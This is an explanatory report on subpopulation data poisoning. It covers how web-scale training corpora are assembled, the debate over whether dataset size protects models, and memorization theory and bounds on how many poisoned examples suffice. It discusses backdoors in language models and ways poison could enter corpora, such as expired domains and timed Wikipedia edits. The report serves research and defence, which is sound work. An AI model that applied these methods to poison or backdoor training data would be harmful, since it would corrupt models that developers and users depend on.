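# Subpopulation data poisoning and the supply chain of large training datasets

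## Training sets, subpopulations and data poisoning

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model in which the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A subpopulation attack makes the model fail on one group of inputs, such as photographs of people in one age band or texts on one topic, while leaving its behavior on other inputs mostly unchanged. Because the group is small, the model's average score barely falls. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues introduced the attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) and thought it particularly relevant to large and diverse datasets, the kind on which developers now train language and image models. Whether size and diversity help the attacker depends on how a model learns from the groups in its training data and on how that data is assembled.

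### How a model learns from examples

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes: photographs into cats and dogs, say, or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Its developer starts with a training set $D$ of $n$ examples, each a pair $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input and its label. The model is in effect a long formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and for any input it returns a probability for each class. Training adjusts $\theta$ so as to raise the probabilities of the given labels. The usual measure of failure is a loss called cross-entropy:

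$$\ell(D,\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log f_\theta(x_i)_{y_i}$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the model's probability for the label of example $i$. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a probability near 0 adds a great deal. To bring the loss down, the training program takes a small random batch $B$ of examples, works out the direction in which the loss on that batch falls most steeply, and moves the parameters a little way in that direction:

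$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(B,\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of each step, and the program repeats the step until the loss stops improving or time runs out.

This procedure fits the parameters to false labels in the same way as to true ones. Because the loss is an average over the training examples, a model can achieve a very low loss while doing badly on a group that supplies only one example in a thousand.

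A language model learns the same way. The input is a stretch of text, and the label is the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers can train on the open web because the text already contains the labels, so no annotator has to supply them. But this also means that whoever writes a web page writes both the inputs and the labels.

### How developers build a web-scraped corpus

A web-scraped corpus is a training dataset that software assembles by collecting public web pages. Many developers release a model without its training data, so details of the data are often not public. But *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data and code for every stage. Its data sources are largely of the types that other open projects use.

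Most of their text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of automatically collected web pages. The team extracted plain text from 104 of its snapshots, which run to the end of 2024, and got 252.6 billion documents. Automatic filters then removed pages from blocklisted addresses, pages of extreme length, spam, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies reduced this to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. A last pass cut long passages that recur across pages and left 9.7 billion documents, but no step checked whether a page's content was true.

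The developers must then decide how much of each kind of text to train the model on, a step called mixing. Ettinger and colleagues used classifiers to sort the web documents into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 tiers of quality. They trained many very small models on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance. From a pool of about 9 trillion tokens they drew a mix of about 6 trillion. Web pages from Common Crawl make up 76.1% of that mix, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04%. Program code grew from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the mix because the team repeated it. So a group's share of the training data is partly the developer's choice, and can be well above or below its share of the web.

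Pretraining is the long first stage of training on such a mix. Olmo 3 is pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained in two shorter stages on more selective material. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant. Olmo 3 first learns to imitate example answers, then to favour the better of two, and finally to produce answers that earn a reward, often from software that can check them.

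### Subpopulations and the long tail

Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close to one another under some distance function. They leave the choice of function open, and many groups fit the definition. One example is the green cars within the car class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Another is the set of sentences containing a particular word in a translation system's data. Neither group has its own label, so a test that reports accuracy by class can miss them.

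An attacker or an auditor can define groups in two ways. The first uses annotations such as age or colour, and sets the distance between two inputs to 0 if they belong to the same group and 1 if they don't. This matches how research on algorithmic fairness defines groups. The second uses the model's internal representation. A neural network turns each input, layer by layer, into lists of numbers. Inputs it processes similarly end up with similar lists, so a clustering program can group them. These clusters need not match any human category. In a set of face photographs, Jagielski and colleagues found one cluster of mostly older white men and another of mostly men with beards or darker skin, with perhaps some white men in dim light.

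Groups also vary widely in size. A collection of car photographs will contain many black or white cars and very few purple ones. In text, a few words appear in nearly every paragraph, while most of the vocabulary appears rarely. The rare groups are collectively called the long tail. Each has a negligible effect on the average, but together they may make up a good part of the data.

### Four aims of poisoning

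Jagielski and colleagues divide poisoning attacks into four kinds, based on which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong and which inputs the attacker wants it to get right.

| Kind | Where the attacker wants errors | Where the model should work as before | Must someone alter inputs at the time of use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | All inputs | Nowhere | No |
| Targeted | A few inputs known in advance | All other inputs | No |
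| Backdoor | Any input that carries the trigger | All inputs without the trigger | Yes |
| Subpopulation | Natural inputs from one group, including unseen ones | All inputs outside the group | No |

Availability attacks are the oldest kind of data poisoning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), traces the first known case to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. These attacks make the whole model worse, so the developer's ordinary performance measures usually reveal them. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) notes that targeted attacks cause no significant loss of overall performance and are harder to detect. However, the attacker must know the exact inputs beforehand, and the damage does not carry over to new ones.

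In a backdoor attack, the training data teaches the model to associate a trigger, such as a small visual patch, with an output the attacker chose. The model then misbehaves on any input that contains the trigger, but someone has to put the trigger there. In a subpopulation attack, the attacker does not need to do anything after training, because ordinary users supply the inputs on which the model fails. The interactive article *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* gives two motives: a malware author may want a detector to classify their family of malware as harmless, and someone may want a hiring tool to favour or reject one demographic group.

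Subpopulation attacks lie between targeted attacks and availability attacks, depending on the size of the group they affect. At the extremes, an attack on a single known input is a targeted attack, and an attack on every input is an availability attack. The cases of interest are those where the group is large enough for the model's errors on it to matter but small enough that average accuracy barely changes.

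Other authors classify poisoning attacks differently. NIST treats subpopulation attacks as a kind of targeted poisoning, and adds that they need a number of poisoned examples proportional to the size of the group. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats backdoor attacks, too, as a special case of targeted attacks. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists only two broad goals, availability and integrity, and places backdoors under integrity. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from attacks on overall performance to backdoors, with no separate category for attacks on natural groups.

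These are mostly differences in classification, but one is substantive. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes the inputs that carry a trigger as an "adversarially constructed subpopulation". On that reading, a backdoor attack is a subpopulation attack on a group that the attacker created. It still differs from an attack on a natural group in what a test can find. An ordinary test set contains no inputs with the trigger, so scores on it will not reveal the backdoor, however finely the tester breaks them down. The same test set may well contain a few members of a natural group, and a tester who knew which group to look at could measure the damage.

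### Target damage and collateral damage

The formal definition has three ingredients: a learning algorithm $A$, a clean training set $D$, and a set of poisoned examples $D_p$ that the attacker adds to it. The attacker also picks a filter function $\mathcal{F}$, a rule that returns 1 for every input in the group and 0 for every other input. Jagielski and colleagues then measure two quantities:

$$\text{Target}(\mathcal{F},D_p)=\Pr\big[M_{\text{poisoned}}(x)\neq y\,\big|\,\mathcal{F}(x)=1\big]-\Pr\big[M_{\text{clean}}(x)\neq y\,\big|\,\mathcal{F}(x)=1\big]$$

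$$\text{Collat}(\mathcal{F},D_p)=\Pr\big[M_{\text{poisoned}}(x)\neq y\,\big|\,\mathcal{F}(x)=0\big]-\Pr\big[M_{\text{clean}}(x)\neq y\,\big|\,\mathcal{F}(x)=0\big]$$

Here $M_{\text{clean}}=A(D)$ is the model trained on the clean data, and $M_{\text{poisoned}}=A(D\cup D_p)$ is the model trained on the clean and poisoned data together. Each $\Pr$ is an error rate, the probability that the model's output for a new example $(x,y)$ from the same source as the clean data differs from the true label $y$. The condition after the vertical bar restricts the examples to the group or to everything outside it.

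Target damage is the accuracy lost on the group because of the poison, and collateral damage is the accuracy lost elsewhere. If a clean model is wrong on 10% of the group and the poisoned model is wrong on 60%, the target damage is 0.5. The attacker wants high target damage, low collateral damage and few poisoned examples. Jagielski and colleagues estimate both kinds of damage on test examples that neither the model nor the attacker has seen, so high target damage means that the attack affects the group as a whole and not just some chosen members.

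The formulas count any wrong label as an error; a variant would count only errors towards one class. The formulas fit classifiers best, because a language model that writes free text has no single correct label for an answer. To measure damage to such a model, researchers must first decide what counts as a wrong answer.

### Two ratios that are easy to confuse

The poisoning ratio $\alpha$ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean training examples in the attacked group. The mixture weight $\gamma$ is that group's share of the whole data distribution. Jagielski and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the poisoning ratio in their experiments and for the mixture weight in their theory, so this report uses $\gamma$ for the mixture weight.

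One of their experiments on face photographs shows how far apart the numbers can be. The clean training set held 7,000 images, and the attack added 29 poisoned ones at $\alpha = 1$, which means that the group itself had about 29 clean images. An $\alpha$ of 1 sounds like a massive intervention, and for the group it is one, since half of its examples are now false. Yet 29 images amount to only about 0.4% of the clean training set. The group's weight $\gamma$ is also about 0.4%, and in general, for $p$ poisoned and $n$ clean examples,

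$$\frac{p}{n} = \alpha\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the group's share of the clean training set.

Some works, including *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, report $p/n$ instead of $\alpha$. Here, a $p/n$ of 1% would mean 70 images, more than twice as many as the group has.

The weight $\gamma$ also explains why the average score is such a poor alarm. The loss of accuracy over all inputs is

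$$\gamma\cdot\text{Target} + (1-\gamma)\cdot\text{Collat}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.4% and there is no collateral damage, a model that failed on every member of the group would lose at most 0.4 percentage points of overall accuracy. A developer could easily attribute that drop to chance variation between training runs.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Jagielski and colleagues assume a fairly weak attacker, who can add examples to the training set but cannot remove or change anyone else's. The attacker cannot see the actual training data or the finished model's parameters, and cannot change the inputs that users later submit. This describes someone who puts material where a developer will probably collect it along with a large amount of legitimate material.

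Jagielski and colleagues assume that the attacker has a separate dataset from the same source as the training data, enough computing power to train a comparable model, and knowledge of the loss function and the model's architecture (the layout of its layers). In one experiment the attacker doesn't know the architecture, and the attack is weaker but still works. For a web-scraped corpus, the separate dataset is probably the easiest requirement to meet, since anyone can download Common Crawl. The computing power needed depends on the model being attacked. A model comparable to a small image classifier costs little to train, but few attackers could pay to pretrain a model on 6 trillion tokens.

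Another assumption is that the attacker controls the labels, which is more realistic in some settings than in others. In malware detection, NIST notes, attackers can submit files, but outside tools such as antivirus programs label them, so the attacker has to work with correct labels. In language model pretraining, no outside party assigns the labels, because each label is simply the next word in the text.

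## Three views of how dataset size affects the risk

A larger dataset could help or hinder an attacker who can only add examples to it. On what may be called the dilution view, extra clean data weakens the poison. On the exposure view, a large and diverse dataset contains many small groups that an attacker can corrupt easily and without anyone noticing. On the custody view, how models learn matters less, and the danger comes from copying pages without knowing who controls them or whether they have changed. Some researchers hold more than one of these views.

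### The dilution view

For years researchers measured the size of poisoning attacks as a percentage of the training data. Jagielski and colleagues wrote that earlier availability and backdoor attacks needed a relatively large share, such as 10% or 20%. Later work on language models used smaller amounts but often still reported them as percentages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment that poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. A newer study by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic, covered by the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), still gives the amount of poison as 0.1% of the text.

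If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, a large dataset is a strong protection. Poisoning 0.1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, for example, would take up to 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million documents at 1,680 tokens each, the average length of a poisoned document in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Developers train larger models on more data, so the required volume of text would soon become unrealistic, and the practical risk should fall with scale. Souly and colleagues describe this reasoning in order to challenge it.

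The view also has support in theory. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, asked how much poison would defeat even the best possible learning method. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some method can learn to label a given input reliably, and let $N$ be the size of the training set. They conjecture that the largest number of poisoned examples any method can tolerate is

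$$p_{\max}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{N}{n}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". The intuition is that if one example in every $n$ is false, a sample just large enough to learn from will on average contain a false one.

A learner could approach this limit with a defence called Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the training set into about $N/n$ parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on the part that contains it, so the attacker must poison many parts to change the result of the vote. If a task needs 1,000 clean examples, a training set of 1 million can tolerate on the order of 1,000 poisoned ones, and a set of 10 million on the order of 10,000. Wang and colleagues also report an earlier result by Gao and colleagues that poisoning is defendable if the number of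 poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset.

However, Wang and colleagues proved their conjecture only for certain simplified tasks. It also concerns the best possible defence, so it offers no guarantee to a developer who trains one model on all the data at once.

Developers have a more practical reason to trust large datasets. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, explain that the field has accepted unchecked data partly because neural networks withstand large amounts of random label noise. Suppose half the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over the nine other classes. For any kind of input, the true label still appears on 50% of the examples, and each false label appears on less than 6%. More data makes the true label easier to distinguish. But this works only if the errors are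 random, and Carlini and colleagues stress that far less deliberate noise can cause targeted mistakes.

Supporters of the dilution view also expect developers to filter out much of the poison. This argument came up in January 2026, when opponents of AI launched Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to plant links to faulty code for crawlers to collect. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, was unsure whether companies could easily filter out the faulty code. In *Poison Fountain*, a discussion that atomic128 opened on the technology forum Hacker News, several commenters were confident that they could. One, Ifkaluva, wrote that the big laboratories test which data improves a model and even train proxy models to predict this. Another, mapontosevenths, argued that junk text has unusual statistics and that search companies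 have been filtering it for decades. SpicyLemonZest replied with a code sample that looked ordinary but contained wrong constants, which a filter for gibberish might well miss. These commenters are pseudonymous, and none of them gave figures for how much poison the filters catch.

Eric Hal Schwartz makes a similar argument in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. He writes that AI companies clean and review their data, so corrupting a commercial system takes much more than a misleading Wikipedia paragraph. He is more worried about the models that hospitals, banks and government agencies use, because these are often trained on narrower datasets with fewer security checks.

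### The exposure view

Jagielski and colleagues, by contrast, argue that modern datasets are so large and diverse that developers can hardly guarantee their trustworthiness. They also link their attack to research on algorithmic fairness, which has found that classifiers may behave differently for different minority groups. They believe this disparity contributes to the models' vulnerability.

An attacker who targets one group has to outweigh only that group's clean examples. In the face-photograph experiment, 29 poisoned images were enough to match them. If 29 false labels had fallen at random across all 7,000 images, the group would most likely have received none, since the expected number is 0.12. A network's tolerance of random noise is therefore weak evidence that it will tolerate noise that an attacker concentrates on one group.

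The average score then hides the damage. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of inputs and the model's accuracy on it falls from 90% to 20%, with no collateral damage. The loss of overall accuracy is

$$0.001\times(0.90-0.20)=0.0007$$

or 0.07 percentage points. A test set of 10,000 examples would contain about ten members of the group. The clean model would get nine of them right and the poisoned model two, so the attack would add seven errors in 10,000.

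Even without an attack, two training runs on the same data usually produce slightly different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the batches are random. Suppose two such models are equally good, but on 100 of the 10,000 test examples one is right and the other is wrong. If chance decides which one is right, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 10 examples, or 0.10 percentage points, so a drop of seven examples would not be unusual. An attacker could cause the same drop in about 14 groups of this size before overall accuracy fell by one percentage point.

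A tester who knew to score the group separately would see correct answers fall from nine to two, a drop that would almost never happen by chance. But if the group were ten times rarer, the same test set would contain only one member on average, so even a separate score would mean little. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* similarly argues that a few hundred files can easily escape detection in a language model's training data because that data is so extensive and varied.

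This argument is stronger for diversity than for size. Suppose a dataset of 1 million examples contains 1,000 from the group. If the developer collects ten times as much of the same mixture, the group grows to 10,000 examples, and the attacker needs ten times as many poisoned ones to make up the same share of it. But if the developer reaches 10 million by adding new topics, the group still has 1,000 examples. The attacker needs no more poisoned examples than before, and the overall loss of accuracy shrinks from 0.07 to 0.007 percentage points. A real corpus probably grows in both ways.

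The lethal dose conjecture is compatible with this. Wang and colleagues prove it for some tasks, including one with $m$ equally common inputs whose labels are unrelated, so a learner can only memorize them. In that task, $n$ grows in proportion to $m$, and the tolerable amount of poison is proportional to $N/m$, the average number of training examples per input. If $N$ and $m$ grow at the same rate, the extra data gives no extra protection.

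### The custody view

Both arguments start with the poison already in the training set. Carlini and colleagues point out that a vast literature does the same, and they ask whether an attacker can get poison into the set. They conclude that an attacker can, because of how maintainers distribute large datasets.

The maintainers of some image datasets publish only a list of web addresses and captions, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Each user then downloads the images, perhaps years later. An address may no longer serve the image the maintainer saw, and the domain may have expired and passed to a new owner. Other datasets are periodic copies of pages that the public can edit, such as Wikipedia, and a copy can preserve a false edit that a moderator removes minutes later.

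On this view, size matters mainly because it changes how developers collect data. Nobody can check billions of examples by hand. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a language model with 500 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens to train most efficiently, more than ten times what developers were then using for models of that size. To get that much data, developers turn to sources they know less about. Florian Tramèr, a coauthor, also blamed the collection process in an interview with IEEE Spectrum, saying that large models need enormous amounts of data.

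A small dataset with the same gaps in custody would have the same problem, so the remedy is to secure the supply chain. Carlini and colleagues recommend that maintainers publish cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed. For editable pages, they recommend copying the pages in a random order or waiting long enough for moderators to correct false edits. These measures do not change the learning algorithm. They are also limited, because a hash can show that a page has not changed but not that it was true to begin with.

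In Fortune (2025), Vasilios Mavroudis, a coauthor of the study by Souly and colleagues, suggested that AI companies treat their data pipelines as manufacturers treat supply chains, with more careful checks on sources, stricter filtering and more testing after training. He also warned defenders not to rely on dataset size alone. A 2025 information sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners similarly describes data as a critical component of the AI supply chain, according to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*.

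Alina Oprea, a coauthor of the paper that introduced subpopulation attacks, also thinks custody matters. She told The Economist in *Digital poisons* that developers usually train safety-critical systems on closed datasets that people have curated and labelled, and that poison would be noticed there. This seems to conflict with Schwartz's worry about the narrower datasets of hospitals and banks. Both could be right about different institutions, because a closed dataset offers this protection only if someone examines it.

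Bruce Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a writer who spent only 20 minutes on an invented article for a personal website. In less than a day, leading chatbots were presenting its claims as fact. That is very fast for new training data to affect a chatbot, so the chatbots probably found the page through live web search. If so, the case is evidence of poor checking of web sources, not of poisoned training data.

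### Where the views part

A central disagreement is about how much a model's predictions for one group depend on training data from other groups. If its answers on a rare topic depend only on the training examples about that topic, a trillion tokens on other subjects will not protect them. If they also depend on examples about related topics, clean data on those topics may counteract some of the false examples, which makes the dilution view more plausible.

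Groups may also differ in how much poison they can withstand. Wang and colleagues expect differences even among handwritten digits, because a model learns to recognize a 1 easily but needs more examples to learn 6, 8 and 9, which look more alike. The long tail contains many small groups, but we can't infer from their number alone how many an attacker could corrupt with little poison.

It is also unclear whether the attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples. Souly and colleagues found that a nearly constant number of documents could install a backdoor in models trained on very different amounts of data. Anthropic, which took part in the study, notes that earlier research on poisoning language models was mostly small in scale. In a Hacker News discussion of *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*, the user SoftTalker offered a possible explanation,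 which is that the size of the dataset doesn't matter if the trigger is very rare in the clean data. If that is right, the result may not apply to natural groups, which usually have clean examples of their own.

Other experiments had mixed results. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The attack's strength depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with twice as many of each. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) kept the poisoned share at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images. Some attacks became more successful and others less so, with no general pattern.

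In the custody view, the risk depends largely on how easily poison gets into a corpus and past filtering. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, although they considered such attacks practical. The risk also depends on whether a developer can find the poison afterwards, either in the data or through the model's errors.

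## Why a model trained on diverse data decides group by group

A model that pooled all its training examples would do badly on rare groups, because the rest of the data may contain little information about them. If it relies on each group's own examples instead, a few dozen false labels among millions can change its predictions for a small group. Feldman (2019) built a theory on the difficulty of learning rare groups in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, and Jagielski and colleagues used a simpler version of his theoretical model to argue that some learners have no defence against subpopulation attacks.

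### Why accurate models memorize rare examples

Deep neural networks typically classify 95–100% of their training examples correctly, even when their accuracy on new examples is only 50–80%. This requires fitting outliers and mislabelled examples too. The same methods can reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after researchers replace all the labels with random ones. The standard theory of learning treats such fitting as a fault, and Feldman wanted to explain why the most accurate methods do it anyway.

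In his model, the data is a mixture of $k$ groups. Group $i$ has mixture weight $\gamma_i$, and all its members share one true label. For many groups, the learner has no good way to predict that label until it has seen a member. If the weights are long-tailed, a training set of size $n$ will contain only one example from many of the groups.

Suppose a set of 50,000 bird photographs includes one picture of a certain species in flight, taken from below. Such pictures might make up one in 50,000 of all bird photographs, in which case the example will help with future ones, or one in a billion, in which case it is practically useless. One picture isn't enough to determine which is true. Fitting a useless example does little harm, but ignoring a useful one lowers accuracy on its whole group, so the best policy is to fit both.

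Feldman puts a price on ignoring them. If $s$ is the number of examples that are alone in their group and that method $A$ still gets wrong after training, then

$$\text{err}(A)\;\ge\;\text{opt}+\tau_1\,\mathbb{E}[s],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^2(1-\gamma)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma(1-\gamma)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here $\text{err}(A)$ is the expected error on new inputs and $\text{opt}$ is the lowest any method can achieve. The chance that a group of weight $\gamma$ appears exactly once is proportional to $\gamma(1-\gamma)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the expected weight of a group that has appeared once.

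As an example, Feldman takes $n = 50{,}000$ training examples and 50,000 groups whose weights follow Zipf's law, so the $i$-th most common group has a weight proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then alone in their group, and each one that the model fails to fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to the expected error. In a task with ten equally common classes, a model that only guessed on these examples would have an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15%. If no groups had weights near $1/n$, the added error would be negligible.

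The same reasoning applies to some false labels. When a mislabelled example comes from a group with many other members, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorizing the false one may do harm. But if the example is the only one from its group, the learner should accept its label as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, concludes that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare groups during training.

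This policy is sensible if errors are rare and accidental. But an attacker can exploit it by supplying the only example of a group, because a learner tuned for accuracy will tend to fit that example. The developer could limit memorization, but would lose accuracy. Differentially private training, which formally restricts the influence of any single example, is one way to do this. Feldman cites earlier experiments in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The theory implies that accuracy falls more for rare groups than for common ones.

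*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, describes a later information-theoretic proof that a model must memorize any example that is the only one in its group. But it notes that it is unclear how closely such theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

### How much real image models memorize

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real datasets. They measured the memorization of example $i$ as the difference it makes to the model's accuracy on itself:

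$$\text{mem}(A,D,i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(D)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(D\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

In the first term the model $h$ trains on the whole dataset $D$, and in the second it trains on everything except example $i$. A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because that example was in its training data. Leaving out each example in turn would have taken millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the models trained on a given example with those trained without it.

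On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorization value of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random examples. Some of the memorized images were unusual examples that help the model classify new inputs, and others were outliers or mislabelled.

The theory also predicts that a single memorized example sometimes decides how the model handles a similar new input. Feldman and Zhang therefore looked for pairs of a memorized training image and a test image of the same class, in which the training image raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. CIFAR-100, in the table below, is a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

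| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images affected | Share of the test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

MNIST has little variety and many examples per class, so the low count there fits the theory. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang removed every training image that belonged to a pair. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounted for nearly all of the 2.54-point drop over the whole test set. So these training images greatly affected accuracy on a few inputs and had very little effect on the rest.

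The same figures are also evidence that the models don't depend entirely on the group. Without their most influential training images, the models still got 45% of the affected test images right, compared with 1% for guessing. That accuracy must have come from the remaining training data, possibly in part from other members of the same group.

There are two further reasons for caution. First, when the influence exceeded 40 percentage points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs, although more than 80% of the pairs fell below that level. Second, the experiment removed correct examples, whereas an attacker adds false ones. There was less evidence for text, and *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes its test of the theory on language tasks as the first.

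### The impossibility theorem

In a locally dependent learner, the prediction for an input depends only on the training examples in that input's group. Jagielski and colleagues define an idealized version for tasks with two labels. The learner receives a dataset and a rule that assigns every input to one of $k$ non-overlapping groups, and it returns one label per group, based only on the labels of that group's examples. To make as few errors as possible on the training data, it must choose the majority label in each group.

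The theorem is that for any dataset of $n$ examples in $k$ groups, an attack with at most $n/k$ poisoned examples can stop all such learners from reliably giving their original answer. Since $k$ groups share $n$ examples, the smallest group has some number $m \le n/k$ of them. The attack adds $m$ examples of that group with the opposite labels, so the learner has two equal sets of contradictory labels. It would have received exactly the same data if the original labels had been the poison and the added ones the truth. Whatever rule it uses, it must answer the same way in both cases, so it cannot do better than chance across the two.

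The theorem as printed is off by one example. It gives a probability below one half that the original answer survives, but $m$ opposite labels only tie the vote, and a learner that breaks ties at random keeps its answer with probability exactly one half. The attacker needs one more label to overturn it. If the clean labels already disagree, the attacker needs fewer. For example, if 70 of 100 labels are 1 and 30 are 0, adding 41 zeros is enough.

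Neural networks minimize cross-entropy instead of counting errors, but this does not move the threshold in the idealized setting. If all $m$ clean labels agree, and the learner must give the whole group a single probability for the false label, the loss is lowest when that probability equals the false label's share of the group's examples:

$$q=\frac{p}{m+p}$$

where $p$ is the number of poisoned examples. This exceeds one half as soon as $p$ exceeds $m$. A classifier that returns the more probable label would change its answer at that point. A language model that drew its answers at random from the same probabilities would have no such threshold, and would give the false answer more often with every poisoned example.

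### What the theorem implies about size and diversity

Take a dataset of 1 million examples in 10,000 groups. The smallest group has at most 100 examples, so 100 contrary labels, or 0.01% of the data, are enough to tie its vote. The limit changes as follows when the dataset or the number of groups grows:

| Training examples ($n$) | Groups ($k$) | Most the smallest group can have ($n/k$) | Share of the clean data ($1/k$) |
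|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.001% |

The limit depends on the amount of data per group, so the theorem supports the exposure view for datasets that are more diverse, but not for datasets that are only larger. The amount of data per group has the same form as the ratio $N/m$ in Wang and colleagues' memorization task.

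The limit of $n/k$ favors the defender because it assumes that the groups could all be equally large. Under Zipf's law, the largest of 10,000 groups would have about 102,000 of the million examples, and the smallest would have about 10. Roughly 9,000 groups would have fewer than the average of 100 examples, but together they would make up about 23% of the data.

If new data keeps bringing new topics, some groups will always have only one example, and the reasons for memorizing those examples will remain.

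### How many examples the attacker must allow for

An attacker who cannot see the training set doesn't know how many examples of a group it contains. The expected number is $\gamma n$, but the real number $X$ varies by chance. A standard result called the Chernoff inequality limits how far $X$ is likely to exceed its expected value. For any $t>0$,

$$\Pr\big[X>(1+t)\gamma n\big]\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2\gamma n}{2+t}\right)$$

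Setting $t=1$ gives the probability that the group has more than twice its expected size:

$$\Pr[X>2\gamma n]\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma n}{3}\right)$$

An attack with $2\gamma n$ examples will therefore at least match the number of clean examples in the group, except with this probability. For a group that makes up 0.01% of a million examples, $\gamma n$ is 100 and the probability is about 3 in $10^{15}$. For a group with only three expected examples, the inequality gives 37%, so it guarantees little, although the attack uses only six examples.

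Jagielski and colleagues print $\exp(-\gamma n/2)$ instead. Their version of the inequality has $2t$ in the denominator where the standard one has $2+t$, so the standard inequality does not yield their exponent. Even its sharpest form gives only $\exp(-0.386\,\gamma n)$. For large groups the true probability falls at almost that rate, so the printed bound is too small to be correct. The error has little practical effect. For 1,000 examples and a group with a weight of 1%, they put the probability that 20 poisoned examples are enough at over 99.3%. The standard inequality guarantees only 96.4%, but an exact calculation gives more than 99.8%.

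*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem from the smallest group to any group, with yet another exponent. It states that changing $2\gamma n$ labels succeeds with probability $1-\exp(-9\gamma n/5)$, and this bound does follow from the standard inequality, with $t=3$. The attacker changes existing labels instead of adding examples, and is more powerful than one who can only add them. Such an attacker needs to change only a little over half of the group's labels, so $2\gamma n$ changes are enough for any group of fewer than $4\gamma n$ examples, and the failure probability is therefore smaller.

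### When dependence is only partial

Real models are unlikely to give exactly one answer across a whole group. To allow for this, Gupta and colleagues introduce a number $\delta$, adapted from a condition that Feldman calls coupling. If we train a model many times on the same data, we can measure how often the resulting models predict each label for a training example $x$, and how often they predict it for a random member of the same group. A learner is $\delta$-local if these two frequencies never differ by more than $\delta$ for any training example or label. With $\delta=0.1$, if 90% of the models predict 1 for $x$, then between 80% and 100% of predictions across the group must also be 1.

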